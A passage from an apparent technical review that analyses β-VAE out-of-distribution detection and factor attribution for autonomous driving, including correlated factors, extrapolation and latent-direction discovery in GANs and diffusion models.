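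The delay before each alarm could account for most of the 3% missing from the F1-score. The detector took 12.6 frames on average to react, and the two OOD scenes in the F1 test contain about 494 OOD frames. A detector that missed the first 12.6 frames of each scene and made no other mistakes would score about 97.4%. The F1-score therefore depends partly on how long the scenes last. In a two-second burst of heavy rain, the same detector would miss almost half the frames.

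The new road was the hardest test of identifying what caused an alarm. Ramakrishna and colleagues compared their system with chains of one-class classifiers, in which one network detects unusual rain, another detects unusual brightness, and either can raise the alarm. They report a precision of 46% for their system in identifying that neither rain nor brightness was responsible, compared with roughly 1% for the chains.

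The chains were unlikely to do well in this comparison. They had no general detector, so they attributed every alarm to rain or brightness. A fairer test would add a general detector to a chain so that it could use the same decision table.

The 46% is also low in itself, since under the printed formula the system classified the new road correctly in fewer than half the frames. Given the F1-score, the detector can have missed at most about 29 OOD frames in total, or 11% of the new-road scene if all of them were there. If both figures use the printed formulas, a reasoner must have wrongly attributed over 40% of the new-road frames to rain or brightness. The plotted run, in which neither reasoner flagged its factor, would then be better than average.

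Using a few selected dimensions instead of all of them seems to improve detection overall, based on results from three networks other than the best one. In those three, using five dimensions instead of all 30 or 40 raised the F1-score by 5 to 16 percentage points. Minimum sensitivity rose in two of the networks but fell from 73% to 63% in the third, so selection can discard a dimension that matters for a particular factor.

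### Time and memory

Ramakrishna and colleagues measured speed on one processor core to imitate a small onboard computer. The deep SVDD network in the table learns to place familiar images close to a fixed point and scores new ones by their distance from it. The VAE baseline scores an image by how badly the VAE reconstructs it.

| Method | Time per frame | Delay | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE detector | 74.09 ms | 12.6 frames | 2.49 GB |
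| One deep SVDD | 41 ms | 11 frames | 3.2 GB |
| Chain of two deep SVDDs | 43.36 ms | 11.21 frames | 6.4 GB |
| One VAE | 53 ms | 13 frames | 3.6 GB |
| Chain of two VAEs | 57 ms | 12.9 frames | 7.2 GB |

The reasoners needed another 0.23 GB. They ran in parallel with the detector, took about 9 ms and had an average delay of 11.5 frames. The system's main advantage is that it uses less memory than a chain of VAEs, which needs another network for every factor. Ramakrishna and colleagues estimate that 38 factors would require 136.8 GB with a chain and 10.96 GB with their method. The estimate assumes that one encoder can provide usable dimensions for all 38 factors, which is doubtful given how much two factors overlapped.

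The system is slower than the chains. A new frame arrives every 76.9 ms, and the system finishes processing each one with less than 3 ms to spare. The delay of 12.6 frames is almost one second. In that time the simulated car moves about 48 centimetres, and a car at 50 km/h would travel more than 13 metres. Ramakrishna and colleagues note that the window should depend on the car's speed and the camera's frame rate, but they tested only one speed.

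The reported speedup from using fewer dimensions is harder to explain. Using all 30 took about 400 ms in the main study but only 88 ms in the forerunner. Both studies report exactly 74.09 ms for their selected dimensions, even though the main study used five and the forerunner nine. The encoder has to process the whole image however many dimensions are used, and 25 more KL scores take little arithmetic, so most of the extra time probably came from how the program was written.

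### Detecting a change instead of an unfamiliar scene

A separate part of the system detects sudden changes, which can be dangerous even when the conditions before and after are both familiar. It averages the detector's KL scores over the last 20 frames and applies another cumulative sum, with ω = 0.75 and τ = 1.2. In one 50-second scene, the brightness rose at 9.5 seconds and returned to normal at 29.5 seconds. Ramakrishna and colleagues report that the system detected both changes about 11 frames late. This output doesn't show which factor changed because it uses all five dimensions together.

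### Real photographs and small robots

In a small trial on real photographs, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained on only four scenes from nuImages, a dataset of 93,000 street photographs taken twice a second. All training images contained both traffic and pedestrians, and an image counted as OOD if either was missing. Dimension 9 was the traffic reasoner and dimension 22 was the pedestrian reasoner.

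The detector flagged 65 of 70 OOD images and none of the 30 familiar ones. It missed the first five OOD images because the evidence had to build up, and the pedestrian reasoner missed the first nine. The 70 images form a single sequence, so the result is closer to one successful detection than to 65. The familiar sequence is only as long as the 30-image window, which makes it a weak test for false alarms.

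It's also unclear whether the traffic reasoner worked. Ramakrishna and colleagues first say that the traffic in most of the OOD images was within the training range, in which case the reasoner was correct not to respond. They later say it didn't respond because there was almost no traffic, but an absence of traffic was one of the conditions it was meant to detect.

They list several difficulties with real data:

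- The image sequences contain time gaps, especially after the split into training and test images.
- The labels are coarse and take a lot of processing to extract.
- Trees, traffic lights, shadows and reflections affect the latent code.
- It is hard to find similar scenes that differ in only one factor.

Tests on small robots show how much the delay and the false alarms matter outside a simulator. In *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) put a β-VAE detector on a Duckietown robot that had to stop before an obstacle. They used KL scores with a simple threshold and no smoothing over time. The robot stopped in 35 of 40 runs and hit the obstacle in the other five. In each collision, an image taken before the impact scored above the threshold, but the program finished processing it too late.

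The detector in that test processed only 2 to 11 images per run, so a 20-frame window would never have filled. Smoothing can still help by reducing false alarms. Yuhas and colleagues set their threshold at the 80th percentile of familiar scores, so about one familiar image in five would trigger a stop. Because all their runs had an obstacle, the success rate doesn't show how often the robot would stop when nothing was in its way.

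Smoothing doesn't always prevent false alarms either. Bansal and colleagues applied the same chain of p-values, martingale and cumulative sum to brightness on a Duckietown robot. They detected 95.5% of the OOD images but also flagged 25% of the in-distribution ones.

### When an unfamiliar image has an ordinary code

Every step after the encoder depends on the KL score, which measures distance from the standard normal distribution rather than from the training images' codes. *Latent space conditioning for improved classification and anomaly detection* (2019) argues that a VAE's codes can't be treated as samples from one normal distribution when the data contain several classes.

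If familiar images form two groups with means near −2 and 2, as in the earlier example of the unfamiliar city, an unfamiliar image coded near 0 gets a lower KL score than almost every calibration image. Its p-value is then close to 1, and the system treats it as highly typical. More frames like it don't help detection, because the martingale grows only when p-values are small.

A *Gaussian mixture* would detect the gap between the groups. It fits several bell curves to the training codes and flags images whose codes fall where the fitted density is low. If the two curves are centred at −2 and 2 with standard deviation 0.5, the density at 0 is about 1,500 times lower than at either centre. *Video Anomaly Detection and Localization via Gaussian Mixture Fully Convolutional Variational Autoencoder* (2018) uses this method to detect unusual events in video. The logic-constrained VAE also used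 a mixture of two curves, but it was trained differently too, so its better results don't show how much the scoring contributed.

A related problem arises when the whole code is considered. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection using Gaussian Priors and Nonlinear Anomaly Scores* (2023) explains that samples from a standard normal distribution with many dimensions lie mostly in a ring around the origin, with a radius of about the square root of the number of dimensions, or about 5.5 for 30 dimensions. An image encoded near the origin is then unusual, even though its mean is close to 0 in every dimension. This doesn't apply to a reasoner that uses a single dimension, because values near 0 are the most common there.

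Neither a mixture nor any other improvement in scoring can help if the encoder gives an unfamiliar image the same code as a familiar one. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (2018), which tested a robot car in an unfamiliar building, found that most OOD images had unlikely codes, though these codes rarely contained values that never occurred in training. Better scoring can make use of such unlikely codes.

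### Association and cause

When the rain reasoner fires, dimension 2 has been giving unusually high KL scores. This doesn't show that rain made the steering network fail, because the reasoner doesn't use the network's output or internal calculations. The network might steer well despite the rain, or fail because of something else in the same scene.

Cai and Koutsoukos tested their detectors on attacks that use lines painted on the road to mislead a self-driving car. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 simulated episodes, but the car crashed in only 69. In the other 36, the detectors had correctly flagged an unusual road, but it did not cause a crash. Cai and Koutsoukos leave open how to tell from the images alone which episodes will end in a crash.

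In Ramakrishna and colleagues' heavy rain scene, the evidence that rain caused the steering error is that the experiment changed only the rain. On a real road, the reasoner's alarm would be a hypothesis about the cause. An engineer could test it in a simulator by rendering the same frames with less rain and checking whether the steering recovers.

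## Correlated factors, unlisted factors and values outside the training range

Attributing a detector's alarm to rain can be wrong even if the mapping was right for every image used to build it. Rain may always have appeared with dark skies in the training data, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. The rain on the road may also be heavier than any in training, or the real cause may be fog, which nobody listed as a factor. Tests on images similar to the training data don't reveal any of these problems.

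### When rain always comes with dark skies

Measure rain r and darkness d in standard deviations from their training averages, and suppose both are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. VAE training favours dimensions that are independent and standard normal. These two satisfy that exactly:

z₁ = (r + d)/1.95 and z₂ = (r − d)/0.45.

The first dimension, z₁, measures gloomy weather and has a correlation of 0.97 with both rain and darkness. The second, z₂, has a correlation of only 0.22 with rain and −0.22 with darkness. An engineer would probably make z₁ the reasoner for both factors and leave z₂ unlabelled.

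| Scene | Rain | Darkness | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wet day | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Rain under a bright sky | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Dry, dark evening | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | −6.7 |

In bright rain, z₁ has an ordinary value, so its reasoner raises no alarm. If the detector monitors z₂, it raises an alarm, and the decision table gives "something not on the list", although both factors are on the list. The dry evening gets the same KL score in z₂ because the formula squares the mean. If the detector ignores z₂, neither scene triggers an alarm.

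Training can favour such an entangled code. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves that a model with independent latent dimensions can match the distribution of images with correlated factors only if its code is entangled. A disentangled model would also assign probability to combinations that never occur, such as bright rain. In the example, this lowers the average log-likelihood by at least −½ ln(1 − 0.9²), or 0.83 nats per image.

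To measure the effect, they drew training images in which two factors, c₁ and c₂, tended to rise together, with probability proportional to

exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)²/2σ²),

where α matches the ranges of the two factors and a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. For each dataset and strength they trained 180 models, covering six types of VAE, six settings and five seeds. With later experiments on matched pairs, the study had 4,260 models. The table gives their average entanglement score, which is higher when two factors are harder to separate in the code.

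| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Median of other pairs, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DShapes: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two axes of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The strongly correlated 3DShapes models typically had one dimension for size and angle increasing together and another for departures from that pattern, like z₁ and z₂. The effect was much weaker on the other two datasets. Träuble and colleagues also found that standard disentanglement scores, computed over all factors, didn't reveal the problem, so an engineer would need to score the suspect pair separately.

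### Repairing the code with a few labels

Their remedy for a trained model needs images labelled with the two correlated factors. A decision-tree method finds the two dimensions that matter most for predicting them, and a linear regression then replaces those dimensions with estimates of the factors. On 3DShapes at σ = 0.2, 100 labels cut the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17. With 1,000 labels it fell to 0.15, and 10,000 did not lower it further.

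For the rain example, the regression would learn r = 0.97z₁ + 0.22z₂, which gives the correct value of 2 for the bright rainy scene. The engineer could then set a threshold on estimated rain instead of the KL score. However, z₂ would rarely exceed 2 in the images used to fit the regression. At z₂ = 6.7, an error of 0.1 in its coefficient would shift the rain estimate by 0.67. Linear regression can also fail when a factor has no natural order, as with road type. Träuble and colleagues suggest a nonlinear function for such cases.

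Training on matched pairs that differed in one factor worked better still, often giving a perfect DCI score even with strong correlation. The pairs followed the correlation, so a correlated factor usually changed only slightly within a pair. Such slight changes would not be enough for the logic-constrained VAE, because it compares whole partitions. If low rain occurred only in city 3 and moderate rain only in city 4, two of its four partitions would be empty. The other two would differ in both factors, so its rules for rain and city would have nothing to compare.

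### Why independence is the wrong target

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that minimising the mutual information between parts of the code can fail to separate correlated factors, even with full labels, because those factors share information. It proposes making the parts independent only among examples with the same value of a factor. That may not be enough if the label "rain" covers both drizzle and cloudbursts and only cloudbursts darken the sky. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) addresses such cases, where the true codes are independent only among examples of the same hidden subtype.

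Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, prove that demanding independence weakens the link between dimensions and their factors, and that letting each dimension correlate only with its own factor weakens it further. Applied to the rain example, with a code that contains both factors exactly, their formulas give:

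| Requirement | Correlation of rain dimension with rain | With darkness |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond following rain | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Dimensions uncorrelated with each other | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Each dimension correlated only with its own factor | 0.44 | 0 |

The best reasoner is in the first row, because it measures rain itself and correlates with darkness only because rain does. The last row describes a poor reasoner, although it looks the cleanest. Its dimension is (r − 0.9d)/0.44, so a very bright day with average rain (r = 0, d = −2) gives 4.1 and could set off the rain alarm. Sensitivity profiles measured on correlated images can therefore make the wrong dimension look best, which is another reason to change factors one at a time.

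Some newer methods do not require factors to be independent. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) rewards factors that can be recombined into valid images. Its DCI on 3DShapes was 0.84 without correlation and about 0.80 with one, two or three correlated pairs, a drop well within the variation between seeds. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026), however, concludes that ordinary VAEs succeed on well-separated, typically synthetic factors and fail on more complex data, such as data with dependent factors.

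### Testing combinations that never occurred

An engineer can check for correlation directly by testing combinations of factors that are missing from the training data. For rain and brightness, this means tabulating the training images by both factors, rendering images for the empty cells in a simulator, and seeing which reasoners respond.

The results so far are inconclusive. Träuble and colleagues examined the most disentangled of their 180 models trained on 3DShapes data with strongly correlated factors. The model reconstructed large objects at viewing angles never paired with them in training, and the codes for these new combinations extended the pattern of the codes for familiar ones. A linear correction should work well in that case.

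Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, found the opposite with highly disentangled models. For example, they removed every square on the right half of the image from the training data, but kept squares on the left and other shapes on the right. The encoder then gave the missing squares codes that overlapped those of familiar images. Encoders trained directly on the true factor values made similar errors. In *Right for the Right Latent Factors* (2022), baseline models also often reconstructed an unseen pair of colour and shape with the correct colour but the shape paired with that colour in training. By analogy, an encoder might code bright rain as bright, dry weather, and no threshold on that code would detect the rain.

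Montero and colleagues attribute the failures to factors that jointly determine the same pixels. Their models handled unseen pairs of floor and wall colours, which affect separate parts of the picture. Rain and brightness affect the same pixels, which suggests that unseen pairs of them would be harder to handle. But all the failures involved shape, which is a category, while weather varies by degree. An object's size and viewing angle also affect the same pixels, and the model that Träuble and colleagues examined handled those.

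The held-out block should be large. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) found that every model could reconstruct images from one small missing cell, such as ellipses of one size and rotation in one corner. The models failed when every image combining two given factor values was missing. The researchers think the models handled the small cell by relying on similar training images. An engineer should therefore withhold all bright scenes with substantial rain, not just those at one setting of brightness and rain.

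### Rain heavier than any in training

A reasoner has to respond to values that its encoder never processed in training. Montero and colleagues tested models on such values in 2021 by excluding from training every image with a shape in the right half. In a task that required models to combine properties of two images, the reconstruction loss was 32 on training images and 19,139 on images with the missing positions. When only a block of combinations was missing, the loss was 50 on training images and 346 on the missing combinations. Decoders that received the true factor values also failed to extrapolate, so these results are stronger evidence about decoders than about the encoder a reasoner uses.

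Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested encoders more directly in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. They trained over 2,000 models with 17 methods and measured how well each recovered the factors of held-out images. For the β-VAE, a small network trained with labels predicted the factors from the code. The scores below are for MPI3D, a dataset of photographs of objects on a robot arm. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

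| Network | Random test images | Values in gaps between training values | Values beyond the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.79 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| Convolutional network trained with labels | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on other photographs | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

Networks trained with labels usually estimated out-of-range values as closer to the training average than they were. If the average were 25% rain, such a network might estimate 100% rain as 50%. On three of the four datasets, predictions for the out-of-range factors correlated negatively with the true values. When only one factor was out of range, the networks still estimated the others fairly accurately. The rain reasoner might therefore miss heavy rain without another reasoner responding to it by mistake.

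Three hypothetical encoders show how this could affect a threshold. All were trained on 0 to 50% rain and give the same outputs within that range, with a mean of 0 for no rain and 2 for 50% rain, and a variance of 0.1. The alarm sounds when the KL score exceeds 3.

| Rain | KL score, response keeps rising | KL score, response levels off | KL score, response reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
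| 75% | 5.2 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 8.7 | 2.9 | 0.7 |

Only the first encoder triggers the alarm. Lowering the threshold to 2.8 would make the second trigger it too, but ordinary variation between familiar images could easily exceed a margin that small. No threshold would work for the third, because it gives 100% rain about the same score as a light drizzle.

The driving results are better than these experiments might suggest. Rahiminasab and colleagues trained a rain dimension on low and moderate rain, and it still had an AUROC of 0.98 on a test that included dry and heavy-rain images. A detector doesn't need to estimate the new value correctly, as long as the code falls outside the range seen in training. But their heavy rain was only about one and a half times as intense as their moderate rain. In the same comparison, the dimension chosen after training separated dry images from familiar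 ones but responded too weakly to other changes in rain, so a reasoner can evidently work at one end of its range and not at the other.

Testing on a held-out range reveals this before deployment. The engineer trains on 0 to 50% rain, renders the same frames in steps up to 100%, and plots the mean and KL score of the rain dimension. One test at 60% is not enough, because the response could reverse at 80%. Factors that can go above or below the training range, such as the height of the sun, need testing in both directions. Gaps within the range need testing too. A reasoner trained only on low and moderate rain might raise an alarm at an intensity between them, even though a driving network that works at both would probably work there too.

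### Fog, a dirty lens and other unlisted factors

Rahiminasab and colleagues' isolation rule applies only to the factors used to form the partitions, so no term in the objective covers fog. They say their method can disentangle the code adequately even when some factors are unobserved in training, but their tests varied only rain and city.

Suppose the encoder detects rain by the loss of contrast, with low rain removing 10% of the contrast and moderate rain 30%. The mean of the rain dimension is 10 × (contrast loss − 0.2), which gives −1 for low rain and 1 for moderate rain. If both cities have the same contrast, this dimension separates the rain levels and does not vary with the city, as the rules require. Dry fog that removes 60% of the contrast then gives a mean of 4, far from the values for low and moderate rain, and the system identifies rain as the cause. A dirty lens could have the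 same effect.

An unlisted factor can also hide a listed one. Heavy rain that removes 50% of the contrast would normally give a mean of 3. If glare from a low sun restores 20 percentage points of contrast, the mean falls to 1, which is typical of moderate rain, so the rain reasoner would not flag the image. A general detector might still respond to the glare, and the verdict would then be "none of the listed factors", although the rain is heavier than any in training.

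That verdict is therefore reliable only if unlisted factors don't affect the reasoners. Otherwise the rain reasoner may stay inactive when the rain is unusual, or activate when something other than rain is the cause. The new-road scene tested this, and Ramakrishna and colleagues' system identified it correctly in fewer than half the frames. The modularity that Schott and colleagues observed is only limited reassurance, because they tested new values and combinations of known factors and deliberately excluded new kinds of change, such as blur.

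Varying more conditions in the training data should help, even if those conditions aren't labelled. If fog density varies at random within every partition, images from different cities will often differ in fog too, so the isolation rule for city will penalise a rain dimension that responds to fog. This works only if fog is unrelated to rain in the training data, and it doesn't guarantee the right response to fog denser than any in training.

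To check for the problem, an engineer can leave a factor out of the training data. In CARLA, the engineer can train without fog, then add it at several densities to otherwise familiar scenes and count how often each reasoner fires. Repeating the test with heavy rain in the scenes would show whether fog can hide the rain. To simulate a dirty lens, the engineer can add blur or spots to the images. The test should cover several unrelated factors, because a rain dimension that is unaffected by fog may still respond to glare.

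Such tests can't rule out every possible cause. If none of the ten withheld factors triggered the reasoners, up to 26% of other factors could still do so, at 95% confidence. This bound assumes that the ten were a random sample of the factors a car might encounter, but engineers can test only the factors they think of.

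## Finding weather and lighting directions in GANs and diffusion models

The β-VAEs in the driving studies produce rough images, and none of those that Sundar and colleagues trained on street photographs could reproduce a pedestrian. Voynov and Babenko (2020) note in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* that GANs could by then generate images that often pass for photographs, while models trained for disentanglement, such as the β-VAE, often produce worse and less varied images. An engineer who wants realistic rain therefore has good reason to look for it in a GAN or a diffusion model.

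The drawback is that a single coordinate of such a model rarely stands for one factor. A factor usually corresponds to an oblique direction, which changes many coordinates at once. If z is the code of an image and n is a direction of length 1, the edited image comes from the code

z′ = z + αn,

where α is the size of the step. With n = (0.6, 0.8) in a two-dimensional space, a step of 1 adds 0.6 to the first coordinate and 0.8 to the second.

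The codes of a GAN usually follow a standard normal distribution, and a plain GAN has no encoder that could favour particular axes, so the rotation argument applies in full. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) point out that the coordinate axes are therefore equivalent to random directions. Each random direction they tried changed pose and appearance together. Most methods for finding better directions in GANs date from 2019 and 2020, before diffusion models became the standard image generators.

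### A linear classifier's normal vector

The most direct method needs a classifier that already recognises the factor. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, assume that a flat boundary in the latent space separates images with an attribute from images without it. They find the boundary as follows:

1. Generate 500,000 images from random codes.
2. Score each image with a classifier for the attribute, such as eyeglasses.
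3. Keep the codes of the 10,000 images with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.
4. Train a linear support vector machine, which fits a flat boundary between two groups, on 70% of these codes.
5. Take the boundary's normal vector, the vector of length 1 perpendicular to it, as the direction.

The direction is named after the classifier's label. On PGGAN, an early high-resolution GAN, the boundaries correctly classified over 95% of the held-out extreme images and over 75% of the less clear-cut ones.

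In *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019) had already used this approach on scenes. They trained StyleGAN, a GAN that feeds the code to every layer of its generator, on separate sets of photographs of bridges, churches and towers. They used existing classifiers to score the generated images for 102 scene attributes.

Finding a boundary doesn't prove that the generator can vary the attribute. In a model of bedrooms, even the worst boundary, for "railroad", had an accuracy of 72.3%. Any classifier gives some bedrooms higher railroad scores than others, and a support vector machine can learn to separate them. Yang and colleagues therefore moved 1,000 new codes two units along each direction, classified the images again and computed

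Δs = average of max(score after − score before, 0).

"Sunny" had a high Δs for all three outdoor models. The bridge model also had directions for clouds and vegetation. In the example images, changing one barely affected the other. In the tower model, adding random noise to the cloud direction changed the clouds' shape and sometimes the tower too.

This formula ignores decreases, which can make an unreliable direction look useful. If a step raised the "sunny" score by 0.4 in half the images and lowered it by 0.4 in the other half, Δs would be 0.2, although the average change would be zero. Reporting the average change beside Δs would reveal the problem.

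Yang and colleagues also found that a direction's effect depends on which layers it is applied to. Scene attributes responded best in layers 7 to 12 of 14. When they changed the indoor lighting through only those layers, the furniture stayed the same, but using all the layers changed the furniture too. A complete label for a direction in StyleGAN therefore has to include the layers it is applied to.

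### Principal components

Labels limit the search to factors that someone thought of in advance. Härkönen and colleagues searched without labels by applying principal component analysis to the model's internal codes. StyleGAN first converts the random code z into an intermediate code w, so they drew a million random codes, computed w for each and took the principal components of the w values. BigGAN, another large GAN, has no w, so they analysed the activations of an early layer, then used linear regression to find the direction in z that corresponds to each component.

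A person then moves a slider for each component, chooses the layers it should affect and names what changes. Härkönen and colleagues used this method to find controls for time of day, cloudiness and the lushness of foliage in BigGAN. One direction made images bluer, which could mean winter in some kinds of picture and night in others. A label chosen by looking at one kind of scene may therefore be wrong for another.

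Principal components are ordered by variance, which need not match their importance to a driver. In a face model with 512 components, the first 100 accounted for 85% of the variance. If rain changed the latent code only slightly, its direction could rank low or be spread across several components.

### Closed-form factorisation of the weights

*Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (Shen and Zhou, 2020) introduces SeFa, which finds latent directions from the generator's weights, without labels or sample images. The generator's first step computes y = Az + b, so moving the latent code z by αn changes y by αAn, whatever the image. SeFa finds the unit directions n that maximize ‖An‖², which are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues.

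For example, let A have rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Then AᵀA has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), with eigenvalues 9 and 1. The eigenvector for 9 is (0.71, 0.71), so the most influential direction is diagonal. A step of 1 along it moves y by 3, compared with 2.24 along either axis. The calculation takes less than a second for a real generator. *OptGAN* (2022) argues that SeFa is roughly principal component analysis applied to the weights, whereas GANSpace applies it to the codes.

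Shen and Zhou asked ten people to judge 150 directions per model, 50 at each of three groups of layers. In a model of street scenes, 63 directions changed the image obviously, and 36 of those had a clear meaning. In a model of churches, 91 changed the image obviously, and 81 of those had a clear meaning. The paper's caption swaps the two counts, which would mean that some directions had a clear meaning without an obvious effect. The directions for street scenes were harder to interpret than those for churches, which is discouraging for driving applications.

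People also have to name the directions that SeFa finds. *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization* (2024) examined the first 25 SeFa directions of a face model by hand. Direction 8 controlled eyeglasses in the first two layers and race in layers 6 to 11, so its name depended on the layers as well as its number.

### Directions that a second network can tell apart

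Voynov and Babenko learn a set of directions together with a second network, the reconstructor, while the generator stays fixed. Each training step works like this:

1. Draw a random code z, one of the K directions and a signed step size ε between −6 and 6.
2. Generate one image from z and another from z moved by ε along the direction.
3. Give both images to the reconstructor, which predicts the direction and ε.
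4. Adjust the directions and the reconstructor to lower the loss.

The loss is the cross-entropy for the direction plus 0.25 times the absolute error in ε. The first term favours directions with recognisably different effects, and the second discourages directions that turn every image into the same picture.

The reconstructor could perfectly identify a direction that always made the scene both wetter and darker, even though that direction mixes two factors. Voynov and Babenko therefore also had eleven assessors judge whether each direction had a consistent effect and changed only one factor. Unlike principal components, the learned directions need not be perpendicular, which is why *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) uses Voynov and Babenko's method.

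### Single style channels

StyleGAN2's style parameters are one exception to the rule that coordinates are meaningless in a GAN. The model converts w into 9,088 of these parameters, each of which scales one channel inside the generator. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) used the DCI to score the disentanglement of a face model's latent spaces. The random code z scored 0.31, w 0.54 and the style parameters 0.75. The style parameters' axes are not interchangeable like those of z, because a rotation that mixed the channels would have to pass through the generator's nonlinear steps, which act on each channel separately.

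To find the channel for an attribute, Wu and colleagues need only 10 to 30 example images. They express each channel's value in standard deviations from its average over all generated images, then compute

θ = |mean over the examples| / standard deviation over the examples.

Suppose one channel averages 2 standard deviations above its usual value in foggy scenes, with a spread of 0.5, so its θ is 4. Another channel averages 3 with a spread of 3, so its θ is only 1. The first is the better candidate for fog because it responds in nearly every foggy example. But if all the foggy examples also contained trees, a channel for trees could score just as well.

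Wu and colleagues tested faces, cars and bedrooms, but not weather in street scenes. In the face model, 1,871 channels had a consistently local effect, mostly on clothes or hair. The 3,040 channels that control the conversion to colours affected the whole picture, so lighting directions may be easier to find among them.

### What else changes when a factor changes

An engineer can check a direction by classifying images before and after an edit, for the target factor and for others. The results form a sensitivity profile of the direction. Shen and Zhou did this for 2,000 faces from PGGAN, comparing SeFa with directions from labelled images:

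| Direction and method | Change in "male" score | Change in age score | Change in glasses score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, InterFaceGAN | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Age, SeFa | −0.25 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Glasses, InterFaceGAN | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Glasses, SeFa | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |

Even when labels were used to find it, the direction named "glasses" raised the "male" score more than the glasses score. SeFa had no separate direction for glasses, and its row for glasses is identical to its row for gender. Shen and Zhou explain that glasses change too little of the image for SeFa to pick them out. SeFa could miss small raindrops on a lens for the same reason.

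Shen and colleagues trace such side effects to correlations in the training photographs, where older people and men wear glasses more often. Their remedy is to subtract the overlap between two directions,

n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂.

If n₁ = (0.6, 0.8) stands for rain and n₂ = (1, 0) for darkness, subtracting n₁'s component along n₂ leaves (0, 0.8), which no longer moves the code along the darkness direction. The picture's brightness may still change. In StyleGAN's w space, the directions for age and glasses were already almost perpendicular, yet making a face older could still add glasses.

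These checks also depend on the classifiers, which Yang and colleagues used both to find their directions and to test them. If the "sunny" classifier had responded to blue sky instead of sunny weather, the direction would have changed the sky and still passed. A second classifier trained on other images would be a stronger test, as would asking people what changed.

### Why denoising complicates the search

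A GAN generates an image in a single pass, but a diffusion model runs its network at every denoising step, so its activations depend on the step as well as on the image. A direction measured at one step may have a different effect at another, or no effect if it is applied too late.

Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer questions about the final image from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 partway through generation. They tested it at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28. Answers about lighting, layout and viewpoint improved relatively little after step 6, which suggests these properties form early. Answers about colours and textures improved much more. An engineer should therefore probably apply a brightness direction in the early steps, though fine rain streaks may depend on later ones.

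In a text-to-image model, an engineer can apply a direction to the noisy image, the activations inside the network or the prompt embedding.

Many diffusion models use a U-Net, a network that compresses its input to a small middle layer and then expands it again. Yamamoto and colleagues credit Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) with finding directions in a diffusion model that keep their meaning across steps. The directions are in the middle layer, often called *H-space*, which has since become a common place to search. Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025), in *SCALEX*, compare the main options, and the table adds ELROND, which is newer:

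| Method | Where the direction acts | What the search needs | Where the name comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised search in H-space | Middle layer | A classifier for each attribute | The classifier's label |
| Principal components of H-space | Middle layer | Activations without labels | A person inspecting edits |
| NoiseCLR (2024) | Noisy image | Contrastive training without labels | A person inspecting edits |
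| SCALEX | Middle layer | Text prompts | The prompt |
| ELROND (2026) | Code of one word in the prompt | Images and gradients from one prompt | A person inspecting edits |
| Sparse autoencoder on activations | Layer chosen for study | Many recorded activations | A person comparing images |

Dalva and Yanardag's NoiseCLR uses contrastive training, which rewards a direction when its effects are similar across images and different from those of the other directions. Like Voynov and Babenko's method, it rewards distinct effects regardless of what they mean.

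### Directions from text prompts

SCALEX names each direction after the prompts used to find it, so it needs neither a classifier nor a person to interpret the results. Zeng and colleagues enter a prompt and record the activations in H-space. Ordinary activations vary too much from step to step, so the researchers add a module that lets the model predict the final image in a single step. To look for a rain direction, an engineer could subtract the activations for "a street" from those for "a street in heavy rain".

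The difference would contain everything the model associates with heavy rain, perhaps including umbrellas and darkness. Zeng and colleagues average over several starting noises to remove incidental differences, but they intentionally keep consistent associations because they want to study social bias. These associations would be a problem for OOD reasoning, so the engineer would need to check brightness separately.

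One study measured how much wording matters by comparing professions with male and female versions of each prompt. When "woman" and "man" replaced "female" and "male", the results across professions correlated at 0.92 with the originals. With titles such as "Ms." and "Mr.", the correlation was 0.72. Weather prompts could be similarly sensitive to wording, since "rainy" and "stormy" imply different skies.

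### Directions from differences between images

One prompt can produce very different pictures, depending on the starting noise. Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, use these differences to find directions without naming any factor first:

1. Generate 10,000 images from a prompt such as "A picture of a car".
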